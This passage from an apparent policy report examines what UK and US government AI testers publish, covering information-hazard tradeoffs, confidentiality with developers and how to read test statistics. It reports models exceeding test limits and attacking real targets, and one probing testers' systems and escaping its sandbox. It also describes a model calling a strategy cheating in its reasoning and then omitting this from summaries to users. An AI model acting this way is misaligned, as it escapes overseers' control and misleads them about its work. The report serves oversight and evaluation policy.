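| A security agency's involvement | Exemption 3, if a statute protects that agency's information | Section 23, with no public-interest test |
| Commercial information | Exemption 4 | Section 43, with a public-interest test |
| Internal discussion | Exemption 5 | Sections 35 and 36, with a public-interest test |

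Section 24 applies when secrecy is needed to safeguard national security, whether or not the information is classified. A minister can certify that it is needed, but the department must still weigh the public interest. Section 43 covers trade secrets and information whose release would probably harm someone's commercial interests. The Cabinet Office could argue that publishing a developer's results would harm its sales, and that developers would then stop giving UK AISI their models voluntarily. A requester could reply that millions of people use the products. Section 41, which covers information given to the government in confidence, could be a bigger obstacle because it has no separate public-interest test. However, the law of confidence itself includes a public-interest defence.

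Section 23 is stricter than any of these. It covers information that came from, or relates to, listed security bodies, which include MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The department does not have to show that disclosure would cause harm. UK AISI is not on the list, even under its new name. But the National Cyber Security Centre, which was to work more closely with the institute after the renaming, is part of GCHQ. If the centre helps to design a test or supplies information for it, section 23 may cover the related records. The security mandate could therefore have reduced what the public can demand from the institute, even while the institute chose to publish more.

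A department can also cite sections 23 and 24 together without saying which one applies, so its answer does not reveal whether a security body was involved. In some cases it can refuse to say whether it holds the information.

Neither the Information Commissioner nor a tribunal is known to have ruled on UK AISI's unpublished test results, so how these sections would apply to a particular model's score is still untested.

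### What a request could realistically obtain

A request for the NSA's classified benchmark would almost certainly fail. Exemption 1 protects classified information, and Exemption 3 also applies because a 1959 law lets the agency withhold information about its activities.

CAISI's unpublished evaluations of American models are a more promising target. Lutnick told the centre to lead unclassified evaluations, and Exemption 1 cannot cover their results unless officials classify them. Exemption 4 protects information the government got from a company, but a score from the government's own test is arguably the government's information. Exemption 5 protects drafts and opinions more readily than measurements. A requester might therefore get a table of scores even if the agency removed the staff's recommendations and anything that revealed how an unreleased model works. The developer would probably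 object, and its agreement with the centre might support its case.

In Britain, requests for old results are the most likely to succeed. In May 2024, UK AISI identified five models only by colour. Newer models have long since overtaken them, so naming them now would do less commercial harm and give malicious users little help. The biology scores that the institute withheld for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 would be harder to get, because the questions and methods behind them may still be in use. The department might also cite a separate exemption for unfinished research if it planned to publish the work later.

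Even where the law favours disclosure, requests about the newest models may take too long to resolve. The plaintiff in the D.C. Circuit case filed its requests in January 2020 and was still in court in 2025. A model can be on the market for less time than that, so a plaintiff who wins might get the test results too late to help people decide whether to use the model.

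## When would publishing a test result help someone cause harm?

Publishing some test results could help someone attack people or computer systems. That risk is a stronger reason to withhold a result than a freedom-of-information exemption, which can cover records that would harm nobody if released. Some parts of a test report are far more dangerous to publish than others.

Government testers do much of an attacker's work in advance. They look for the most harmful things a model can do, work out which prompts and tools bring them out, and find ways round the safeguards. They may also have a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and advice from the people who built it. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* acknowledges that evaluators hold sensitive information about how to misuse AI systems and remove their safeguards, and that studying a risk in detail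 often requires highly sensitive information about specific paths to harm. A complete report would make this information available to anyone, and the government could not take it back. The public needs little of that detail to learn that a model is dangerous.

### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The information can be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. It can also be a general idea, because a capable person who knows something is possible may be able to work out the details.

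Bostrom also described an attention hazard, the risk created by drawing attention to a fact that is already public. An attacker has many methods to choose from, and a warning about the most promising one shortens the search.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview give a rough idea of what such a search costs. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes using the model to look for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. A thousand runs cost less than $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw, a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker crash computers remotely, cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. A report that identified the part of the program containing the flaw could save attackers much of the cost of the other runs, even if it included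 no technical detail.

Bostrom thought the right response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, rather than keep the information secret, because ignorance has its own dangers. Hiding information clumsily can also backfire by showing an enemy that it is valuable.

### Taking a test report apart

| Part of the report | What someone could gain | How long the danger lasts | Is it already public? |
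|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of the test | Rivals learn that a model is coming | Until the developer announces it | Often, after release |
| Headline finding | Attackers learn that a method is worth trying | Until it is common knowledge | Often, from the developer |
| Scores | Attackers learn how reliable a model is | Months, until newer models overtake it | Often for hacking, less for biology |
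| Ranking of models | Attackers learn which model to use or steal | Months | Partly, from public benchmarks |
| Methods | Attackers learn to get more out of a model | As long as the technique works | Basic techniques are |
| Test tasks | Attackers get practice problems, and developers can train on them | Until testers retire them, or longer if the answers are dangerous | Only for public benchmarks |
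| Transcripts | Attackers get prompts and steps that worked | As long as the most dangerous detail in them | Rarely |
| Unpatched weaknesses | Attackers get a way in | Until users install a fix | Only if someone else has published them |

An attacker can learn from a score that a model is good at something, but not how to do it. A ranking is more useful, though how useful depends on the subject. A hacker can try several models and see which one produces a working attack. Someone without scientific training can't easily tell whether a model's laboratory instructions are correct, so an official biology ranking would give them information they could not get by experimenting at home. This may be why UK AISI names the models that are best at hacking but not the ones that are best at biology.

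Test methods vary in how much publishing them would help someone cause harm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as a shared interest, but warns that techniques for bringing out more dangerous capabilities "could be sensitive to share". Other techniques are too simple to be worth hiding. For example, Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in an isolated container and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a security flaw.

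Testers can often show what a task is like without giving away its content. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. They changed or removed criteria that biosecurity specialists told them were too sensitive. One criterion asks for a sample question and answer. In their example, they black out the pathogen, the genetic change and the laboratory steps, but the reader can still see the type of problem, the rough length of the answer and how difficult the question is compared with the rest of the test. The criteria also cover the number of questions, how testers graded the answers and how well human experts performed, none of which would help anyone make a weapon.

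Transcripts are the hardest part to clean because they can contain all the others. A single hacking transcript may include the test task, the prompt that got past the safeguards and a flaw in real software. There are also many transcripts to clean. After the incident in July 2026, UK AISI searched about 40,000 old transcripts containing almost four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Staff could not check that many by hand before publication, and an automated filter would probably miss some hazardous details.

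Publishing a weakness in a model's safeguards can help attackers, just as publishing an unpatched software flaw can. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* for giving outside testers more access, but warn that adversaries could benefit if testers leaked what they had learned about bypassing safeguards or about flaws in a developer's filters.

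### Cyber, biological and behavioural findings

A software flaw stops being useful to attackers once everyone has installed the fix. Until then, the fix can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. This used to take a long time. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, which Anthropic cites, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 known flaws.

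AI has made it much faster to turn a security fix into a working attack. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 security fixes for the Firefox browser, and the model turned eight of them into working attacks. The first took less than an hour and was ready 18 days before the Firefox release containing the fix, according to Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours*. SecurityWeek reported that the model also built attacks from eight of 21 Windows fixes within 18 hours, and that Windows fixes typically take seven days to reach 90 per cent of an organisation's computers. Each Windows attack cost about $2,000, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). A tester who wants to publish details safely therefore has to wait until most users have installed the fix.

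Biological findings can stay dangerous much longer than software flaws, which an update can fix. A vaccine or treatment may take years to develop, if one comes at all. The same information can also become more dangerous as equipment improves. Bostrom noted in 2011 that the genomes of several deadly pathogens were already public while machines for making DNA were becoming better and easier to obtain.

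Publishing general findings about biology is less risky. In its Trends Report of December 2025, UK AISI disclosed that models could find the genetic sequences needed to design plasmids (rings of DNA used in genetic engineering) but struggled to complete a design. In the harder version of the test, the model had to identify and retrieve the fragments of a virus. The institute described the task and its results without naming the virus.

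Publishing a finding that a model tends to deceive people usually does little to help an attacker. Criminals want a tool that obeys them, and a model that lies to its users or exceeds its instructions is less useful to them. Customers and other developers most need to know about the finding. After the July incident, UK AISI published a 35-page technical report listing five possible reasons the agents had exceeded the limits of the test, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

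Some details would be hazardous to publish, such as a prompt that reliably makes an agent attack strangers or a list of the actions that a particular monitor fails to notice. Testers can leave these out and still publish how often the behaviour occurred.

### Why testers also hide harmless questions

Some test questions would be safe for anyone to read, but testers still keep them private so that models don't learn the answers in training. A model that has memorised an answer can get the question right without the skill the question was meant to measure.

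Memorised answers raise a model's score. If a model can solve a share *s* of a test by its own ability and has memorised the answers to a share *m*, spread evenly across easy and hard questions, it will score *s* + *m*(1 − *s*). A model that could solve half the test but has memorised a fifth of the answers will score 60 per cent instead of 50, so it will look more dangerous than it is. A developer could also train a model to refuse or fail those particular questions, which would make it look safer.

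Test questions can leak even if the tester never publishes them, because a developer may log everything testers send to its model. UK AISI therefore suggested that developers guarantee not to log its tests. It also wanted to share enough with developers to earn their trust without revealing its full method.

Carlini and colleagues stopped relying on tests that ask a model to reproduce known software flaws, partly because the model may have memorised the flaws. They had the model look for undiscovered flaws instead, which it could not have memorised. Behaviour evaluations have a related problem, because a model that has read about a test scenario may recognise it and behave well only in that scenario.

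This reason for secrecy justifies withholding the questions and answers, but not the scores, and only while testers are still using those questions.

### An invented example

Suppose a government agency tests a new model called Heron before its release. The agency gives Heron 50 private hacking tasks and ten attempts at each. Heron solves 30 of the tasks at least once, while the best model already on sale solves 20. During the tests, Heron discovers two real flaws that nobody knew about, one in a popular file-sharing program and one in an old water-pump controller whose manufacturer has gone out of business. The testers also find a prompt that bypasses Heron's safeguards.

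On the day of Heron's release, the agency could name both models and publish their scores, the number of attempts and the general kinds of tools it used. It could also disclose that the safeguards had failed and that Heron had found two real flaws, without identifying the affected products. These facts would give attackers only a small head start, because they could start testing Heron themselves that day.

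The agency would have to delay publishing other parts. It could describe the flaw in the file-sharing program once the program's makers had fixed it and most users had installed the update. It could publish the prompt after the developer had blocked it and the agency had checked that it did not work on other companies' models. It could release the 50 tasks when it replaced them with new ones, and some transcripts after staff had removed anything still dangerous.

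No fix is coming for the pump controller, so the agency should not publish instructions for attacking it while anyone still uses it. The agency should warn the owners privately. If it can't find them all, it may have to name the controller publicly and advise people to disconnect it, but it can still withhold the instructions.

If the agency had tested Heron on biology, it would have to withhold more of the report permanently, including any instructions that worked. It could still publish a general finding, such as whether Heron helped beginners complete a difficult laboratory task.

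### Can attackers find out for themselves?

Once anyone can use a model, criminals can run their own tests, so withholding its hacking score protects very little. The same is true of a closed model once downloadable ones catch up. In June 2026 Axios reported that some open-source models were already finding software flaws about as well as Mythos, and in July UK AISI estimated that downloadable models were four to seven months behind closed ones.

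The objection is weaker when attackers lack something the testers had. They can't try an unreleased model, and they may not have a version without safeguards. They could learn from an official finding whether a model is worth stealing or jailbreaking. In biology, they may also lack the expertise to judge a model's answers. This supports withholding some biological rankings and the details of working attacks, but is a poor reason to withhold every result.

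### What defenders lose

Secrecy also keeps information from the people who could prevent an attack. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with an earlier Claude model. Mozilla could do this because Anthropic gave it early access, so its success supports warning the right people privately. But a tester can't contact every hospital and small business that runs vulnerable software.

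A public warning can reach the organisations that need to defend themselves without explaining how to carry out an attack. UK AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* when only selected organisations could use the model. It reported that Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level hacking tasks and was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it did in three of ten attempts. The institute also ranked the model against others, reported that it had failed a second simulation, based on industrial equipment, and described the limits of both simulations. It advised organisations to install updates, control access and keep logs. An attacker would learn that the model was powerful, but Anthropic had already announced that.

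Anthropic has moved towards telling defenders more, and sooner. Tech Brew, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company relaxed its confidentiality agreements with organisations that had early access to Mythos so that they could share their findings with other companies and the public. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says that, for flaws it reports from January 2027, the company will usually wait 30 days before sharing details with defenders if the flaw is serious and 45 days otherwise, instead of 90. A shorter wait makes sense if attackers with similar models are likely to find the same flaws.

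### Harmless facts that become dangerous together

Officials sometimes withhold a fact that is harmless alone because an adversary could combine it with others, a rationale lawyers call the mosaic theory. The Windows experiment shows that this danger can be real. Without secret source code, Mythos Preview built an attack from the updated program, public information about the flaw and a tool that partly reconstructs code, all of which were available to anyone.

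Test reports that are harmless separately can help someone cause harm when read together. UK AISI has compared the safeguards of two unnamed models released six months apart. If a later report gave a few more details about either model, readers might work out which product was easier to jailbreak. Bostrom made the broader point that weapons research draws on findings from many fields that may look harmless separately.

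Officials can apply this argument to anything, since almost any fact might be the missing piece of something. Outsiders can't easily disprove the claim because they don't know what the other pieces are. Bostrom also pointed out that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and quoted the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets is many insiders' main source of power. Officials have a stronger case when they can show, at least to an independent reviewer, which facts would combine and what someone could do with them. That would be hard to show for a single overall score.

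### How testers and developers have justified their redactions

UK AISI said it left the details of high-risk tasks out of the Trends Report to prevent misuse. That reason fits the biology tasks well, but it would not have justified withholding the scores too.

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues wrote that more than 99 per cent of the flaws Mythos Preview had found did not yet have a fix, so they considered it irresponsible to disclose the details. They explained exactly how the OpenBSD bug worked, because OpenBSD's developers had fixed it. For an unfixed flaw in a program that runs virtual machines, they withheld even the program's name.

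Anthropic admitted that withholding these documents made some of its claims hard to verify, so it published a hash of each one, a string of characters computed from the document's contents. When Anthropic releases a document, readers can use the hash to check that nobody has changed it. However, a hash can't show that a flaw is serious, and Anthropic had an interest in presenting its new model as powerful. The company hired security contractors to check a sample of 198 reports, and they agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of cases.

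The method also depends on Anthropic releasing the documents on time. The security company VulnCheck found early on that Anthropic had missed the 90-day deadline for revealing ten flaws. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers and knew of fixes for 629, so the danger it cited in April was still present for most of them.

In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, gave more general advice on biological tests in an *Issue Brief*. The brief recommended publishing the research question, the general method, the main findings and the study's limitations. It recommended sharing detailed descriptions of possible attacks only with trusted experts, and specific weaknesses in a model only with those who need to know. Many experts thought that elicitation techniques should be public too, but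 the Forum found too little consensus to recommend this. It suggested that testers could at least disclose how many hours they had spent on elicitation.

The Forum recommended naming a model that is already public, so that outside security experts can help fix it, but advised against publishing that a particular model has a weakness that could greatly increase biological risk. A tester who finds such a weakness in a public model can't follow both recommendations. The second recommendation also suits the Forum's members, who would rather not see their own products named.

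The Forum also accepted that testers may publish less when a model turns out to be dangerous. Withholding hazardous detail is reasonable, but if testers withheld whole reports, readers would see mostly reassuring results and might take a missing report as a sign that the tester had found something alarming. Testers could avoid this by deciding beforehand which basic facts they will publish whatever the result.

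## How does developer confidentiality shape what the public learns?

A test result can stay private even when it is safe to publish, because the developer gave the government access to its model in confidence. Testing is voluntary in both countries, so UK AISI and the American centre work on terms that developers will accept.

### What each side gets

Developers give government testers access that customers never get. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, along with early safeguards and internal security information, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026). When UK AISI tested the safeguards of GPT-5.6, it could read the reasoning of the AI monitor that decides which answers to block and the exact wording of the policy behind those decisions, according to OpenAI's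 *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

In return, the developer gets expert testing before launch. UK AISI reported jailbreaks to OpenAI over several rounds, and OpenAI changed its system after each round. The developer can also tell customers that a government has tested the model.

Developers usually expect confidentiality. Charnock and colleagues list nondisclosure agreements among the standard legal safeguards for outside testing. Such an agreement might cover only what the developer tells the testers, such as how its filters work, which would leave the government free to publish its own findings. If it also covered what the testers discovered themselves, the government would need the developer's permission to publish them.

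### The American agreements

The known terms of the American agreements come from announcements and press reports, which do not reveal how far the confidentiality extends. US AISI signed the first two in 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. Both agreements covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

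Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that all five major American developers were taking part in CAISI's testing once Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026. The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release. NIST added that staff from other agencies may join the tests and give feedback through the government's taskforce on national-security testing. NIST's announcement doesn't address confidentiality or publication, although CAISI's director, Chris Fall, described the work as "in the public interest".

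Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the testing would take place in classified environments, but NIST said only that the agreements "support" such testing. The difference matters because officials would have to declassify a classified result before publishing it.

Rozen (2026) reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* that the Commerce Department had removed the announcement. The report appeared six days after the announcement was made. The link led first to an error message and later to CAISI's website. Neither the department nor the White House immediately answered Reuters' questions, and no explanation has emerged since. The administration was considering an executive order on testing that week, so officials may have wanted to take down terms that were about to change.

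The public lost little information through the removal, though it looks secretive, because NIST's website carries the announcement and several news outlets had already reported its contents. The announcement never included the terms on who may publish what, which would have been the most informative part.

### Trade secrets and embarrassing findings

Some of what testers see is worth protecting. The most valuable secret is a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who stole them could run the model and strip out its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues note that even without the weights, a tester who can see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word can work out parts of its internal structure. Testers who work with several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A launch date is a legitimate secret until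 the launch, while a filter's design stays useful to competitors and attackers for longer.

In the same discussion of security risks, Charnock and colleagues mention "reputational damage if concerning model behaviours became public". This harm to the company comes from customers learning something true and useful about its product, not from theft or an attack.

A tester can usually publish an embarrassing finding without revealing confidential details. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, in every round of its hacking tests on GPT-5.6. The institute often needed only hours to develop them, and they did not seem to make the model less capable. OpenAI did not publish any of the prompts. It also withheld a longer internal report on its safeguards, which included details that might help attackers.

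It is harder to decide how much of a model's written reasoning to publish. UK AISI had full access to GPT-5.6's reasoning and found that the model would describe a strategy as cheating in its reasoning, then play it down or leave it out when summarising its work for the user. Long quotations would be the most convincing evidence, but a developer may reasonably want to keep raw reasoning private because a competitor could use it to train another model. Testers can instead report how often this happened and describe it briefly, but readers then have to trust the testers' interpretation.

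### Would publication end access?

The main argument for confidentiality is that a developer embarrassed by one report may refuse to hand over its next model. The government would then know less about dangerous models, and the public would get no further reports on that developer's models.

OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 suggests that publishing an unfavourable finding does not necessarily cost a government tester its access. In April, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied, and the institute published the finding itself, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then gave the institute early access to GPT-5.6 and let it read the model's full reasoning, which it had not been able to do with GPT-5.5.

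Anthropic also kept cooperating after UK AISI's first report on Claude Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that by May the institute had tested a newer version, the first model to complete its simulated attack on industrial equipment. The institute then got access to Mythos 5, which was otherwise available only to selected American organisations.

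The best evidence for the argument came in September. On 4 August, UK AISI published its account of how Mythos 5 attacked real targets. Four weeks later, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* noted that this had never happened with an Anthropic model before. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* reported that Anthropic gave no reason.

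The White House's request that American agencies test new models first explains the pause in testing better than retaliation by Anthropic does, though the timing would fit retaliation. After the administration reportedly dropped the request, the institute was again testing an unreleased Anthropic model, Mythos 5.2. If Anthropic had been punishing the institute for its August report, it would have had little reason to restore access so soon.

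Because the British tester was shut out, the public had no British result to compare with Anthropic's own figures at launch. Ticong reported that, in the company's simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models in future. That would leave testing to a government that publishes less than Britain's does.

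The UK's experience is not enough to tell us what would happen if a law forced testers to publish everything. UK AISI chooses what to release, and it may have left out the findings most likely to make developers withdraw its access. Developers have tolerated the criticism it publishes, but they might face more under a compulsory rule.

A developer unhappy with publication could also restrict access without refusing it, by shortening the next test or no longer sharing the model's reasoning, and the public might never notice. Charnock and colleagues point out that UK AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, while outside testers have sometimes had more than 20 working days. The claim that publication ends access therefore looks exaggerated, but a gradual loss of access is harder to rule out.

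### Government findings in system cards

Government findings also reach the public through system cards. The developer writes the card and decides which results to include.

| System card | Government tester | What the developer reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | CAISI | Conclusions on biology and hacking, without scores |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | UK AISI | Hacking scores and a universal jailbreak |
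| Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026 | UK AISI | Several vulnerabilities |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | UK AISI | Hacking scores, rates of sabotage and cheating, universal jailbreaks |

The GPT-5.5 card allows a direct comparison because both governments tested the same model. Each had access to a version close to the one OpenAI launched and another that refused fewer requests. OpenAI wrote that CAISI had examined whether the model could help biology experts in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. The tests "did not indicate a broad increase" in such abilities over a version of GPT-5 that does not refuse requests. OpenAI did not describe the scenarios or give a score, and the word "broad" does not rule out an increase in some narrower skill. On hacking, CAISI's specialists saw a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex in tasks such as finding software flaws and choosing targets.

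The British results in the same card are much more specific, so Americans could learn more about an American product from the British tests than from their own government's. GPT-5.5 solved 90.5 per cent of UK AISI's expert-level hacking tasks at least once in five attempts, with a margin of error of 12.9 points, while GPT-5.4 solved 71.4 per cent. OpenAI also reported how much computation the institute allowed per attempt, and that the model was still improving when it reached that limit.

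But the next cards did not include even these brief American findings. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list multiple vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI.

The halt to CAISI's public reports may be the cause. The press reported the halt on the day Anthropic released Fable 5, a month before OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card. Officials could have extended it to what companies may quote. Alternatively, UK AISI may have found more weaknesses, since it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. A lack of American testing is less likely, because CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the government forced the model offline, and Transformer's sources said CAISI was still testing frontier models as before.

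The US government had reportedly asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), yet the model's card included detailed results from Britain and none from the United States.

### Who controls the wording?

OpenAI does not explain in either card how it and the government testers agreed on the text. But it did keep some of UK AISI's least favorable caveats. In April, OpenAI reported that the institute could not check whether the final safeguards worked because OpenAI had supplied a misconfigured version. In July, it included the institute's warning that further testing would probably uncover more jailbreaks like those the institute had already found.

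Developers also control how prominent a finding is. OpenAI opens the GPT-5.6 card by calling its safeguards "our most robust yet" and then lists the six most important things to know. The list omits UK AISI's success in breaking those safeguards in every round, which appears only near the end of a very long document. For tests by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, OpenAI linked to the full report and labelled its own text as a summary, so readers can check what it left out. But the sections on UK AISI's tests mention no separate report.

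What the public learns about an incident can depend on who reports it. In the July card, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6, faced with an impossible task, "ran code on an external service with non-sensitive credentials" and set off a security alert at UK AISI. The institute's July study of cheating appears to describe the same event without naming the model. It reports that the model tried to get into the institute's testing systems, the most alarming detail, which OpenAI omitted.

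The results a developer publishes for a model can change from one system card to the next. In April, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. In its July card, OpenAI reported two of ten for GPT-5.5 and seven of ten for a newer model. The institute may have run the test on GPT-5.5 again, but OpenAI did not explain the change.

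In September, both companies were vague about who had tested their newest models, at least in the passages that most people read. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the company's highest level of hacking risk, OpenAI had said that "relevant government agencies" would test it. Yet the seven-point overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names no government body.

In its summary of Mythos 5.1's safety, Anthropic wrote that an unnamed external "partner" had seen the model exploit a flaw in its closed test environment to read files outside it. The partner was almost certainly not UK AISI, which had no access before the launch. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity but did not report there whether the partner agreed. Because the partner is unnamed, readers who doubt the rating do not know whom to ask about it.

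### What developers have promised to disclose

Voluntary disclosure would be more dependable if developers had committed to it in advance. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' written commitments on managing severe risks from their models. They used 65 criteria, including how openly each company would share evaluation results.

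Scores for sharing results ranged from zero to 77 per cent, with Anthropic the highest. It had promised to give summaries to the public and information to governments, and to notify an authority when a model needed stronger protection than its standard level. OpenAI and Microsoft each scored 64 per cent. OpenAI promised to publish the factors behind its decisions on major releases, and Microsoft promised information about each model's capabilities and limitations. Google DeepMind scored 43 per cent. It said it was "aiming" to inform governments if a model reached a dangerous level of capability and posed a material risk to public safety, but it did not commit to publishing its evaluation results.

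Every company scored zero on the criterion most relevant to government tests because none had promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. A developer could therefore keep all its written promises about openness and still insist on approving a tester's report.

Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had written by December 2025, not what they did, and acknowledged that the scoring involved judgement. OpenAI has in some respects done better than it promised. It published UK AISI's jailbreak findings, although it had not committed to leaving testers' reports free from interference. But a company can stop a voluntary practice without breaking a commitment. It may even have a reason to promise little, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own safety framework.

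CAISI can test Google DeepMind's unreleased models, but it publishes no reports on American models, and the company has not promised to publish the results either. If CAISI found a serious weakness in a Google model, both could keep it private without breaking any known public commitment.

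## What do outside scientists need in order to check a government finding?

Outside scientists can check a published finding only if they know how the testers reached it. Suppose the agency that tested Heron, the invented model from the earlier example, had published only one sentence on biology: "Heron gives beginners no significant help with dangerous laboratory work." The sentence might be true, but a biologist who doubted it would have no description of the tests to examine.

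### What the headline leaves out

The biologist would need to know which version of Heron the agency tested, because developers sometimes lend testers an early version that is less capable than the one they sell. The biologist would also need to know whether the safeguards were on, because a model that refuses to answer gets a low score even if it is able to answer, and someone with a jailbreak may still get the answer. Switching the safeguards off can distort a result too. McCaslin and colleagues note that models with safeguards sometimes score higher than versions without them, possibly because the training that stops a model from refusing also makes it less capable.

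A low score may also reflect poor elicitation, such as a short time limit or missing software tools. The score also depends on the number of attempts. If Heron has a 10 per cent chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has a 65 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten (1 − 0.9^10). An agency could honestly publish either number. The higher one is more relevant to hackers, but the lower one may be more relevant to laboratory beginners, who can't easily tell which attempt succeeded.

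The scoring method can raise or lower the result too. Multiple-choice questions can contain clues to the right answer, and AI graders tend to give higher marks to models from their own family. Readers also need to know how people scored on the same test. A score of 60 per cent would be alarming if specialists had scored 40, but less so if undergraduates had scored 60.

### The STREAM standard

Reports should include all these details under STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in August 2025 for chemical and biological tests. Its criteria cover six subjects: the threat, the design and grading of the test, elicitation, the model's performance, the human or other comparison, and the interpretation of the results. A reviewer gives a report one point for each criterion it fully satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. *What do model reports say about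 their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports from that spring with the standard to find where more detail would help readers.

Under some of the criteria, a report should state which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether the testers decided this before they saw the results. Fixing the threshold in advance stops an agency from moving it after an awkward result. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which science undergraduates score 60 per cent on a multiple-choice test of laboratory problem-solving. A model that scores below 60 per cent has failed a fairly easy test, which is strong evidence that it can't give expert help. A higher score is much weaker evidence that it can, because answering the questions is easier than helping with a real experiment, so the testers would need to do further tests.

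The standard also calls for reporting how long the testers had to interpret the results before the model's release, and whether they disagreed in any important way. Either detail could change how much a reader trusts a reassuring conclusion.

McCaslin and colleagues don't deduct points when a developer leaves hazardous detail out of a report, provided the developer gives that detail to an independent body and the report includes a statement from that body. They suggest that a government AI institute could be that body. For example, a developer could withhold a dangerous elicitation technique if UK AISI confirmed that it had received a description of it. When the institute itself runs the tests, however, it can't provide independent confirmation, so a similar statement would have to come from someone else.

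McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to judge only how a test is reported, so a report that fully describes a test can get full marks even if the test was bad or the model is unsafe. They aimed the first version at benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, including longer tasks for AI agents. Studies of how much AI helps people, and attempts to break a model's safeguards, need further criteria.

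Governments have begun to write similar guidance. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft meant to make AI tests more valid, transparent and reproducible. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers pointed CAISI to their work on the reliability of AI agents. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document that doesn't cover tests of safeguards or agents, though it refers readers to CAISI's draft and other guides for agents. Guidance on reporting tests of agents is especially important because much of what the British and American institutes have published about hacking comes from such tests.

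### How much does a run of failures show?

Suppose the agency asked Heron to complete a dangerous task 20 times and it failed every time. A reader might conclude that Heron can't do the task, but 20 failures are weaker evidence than they seem. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians find the upper 95 per cent confidence limit by asking how high *p* could be before this chance fell below 5 per cent:

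(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With no successes in 20 attempts, the upper limit on Heron's success rate is about 14 per cent, so Heron could succeed roughly one time in seven and the agency might still have seen only failures. With no successes in 200 attempts, the limit falls to about 1.5 per cent.

Even a 1.5 per cent success rate may be too high, because an attacker can keep trying. Someone who made 100 independent attempts at that rate would have a 78 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Readers therefore need to know how many attempts the testers made before they can decide whether "no successes" is reassuring.

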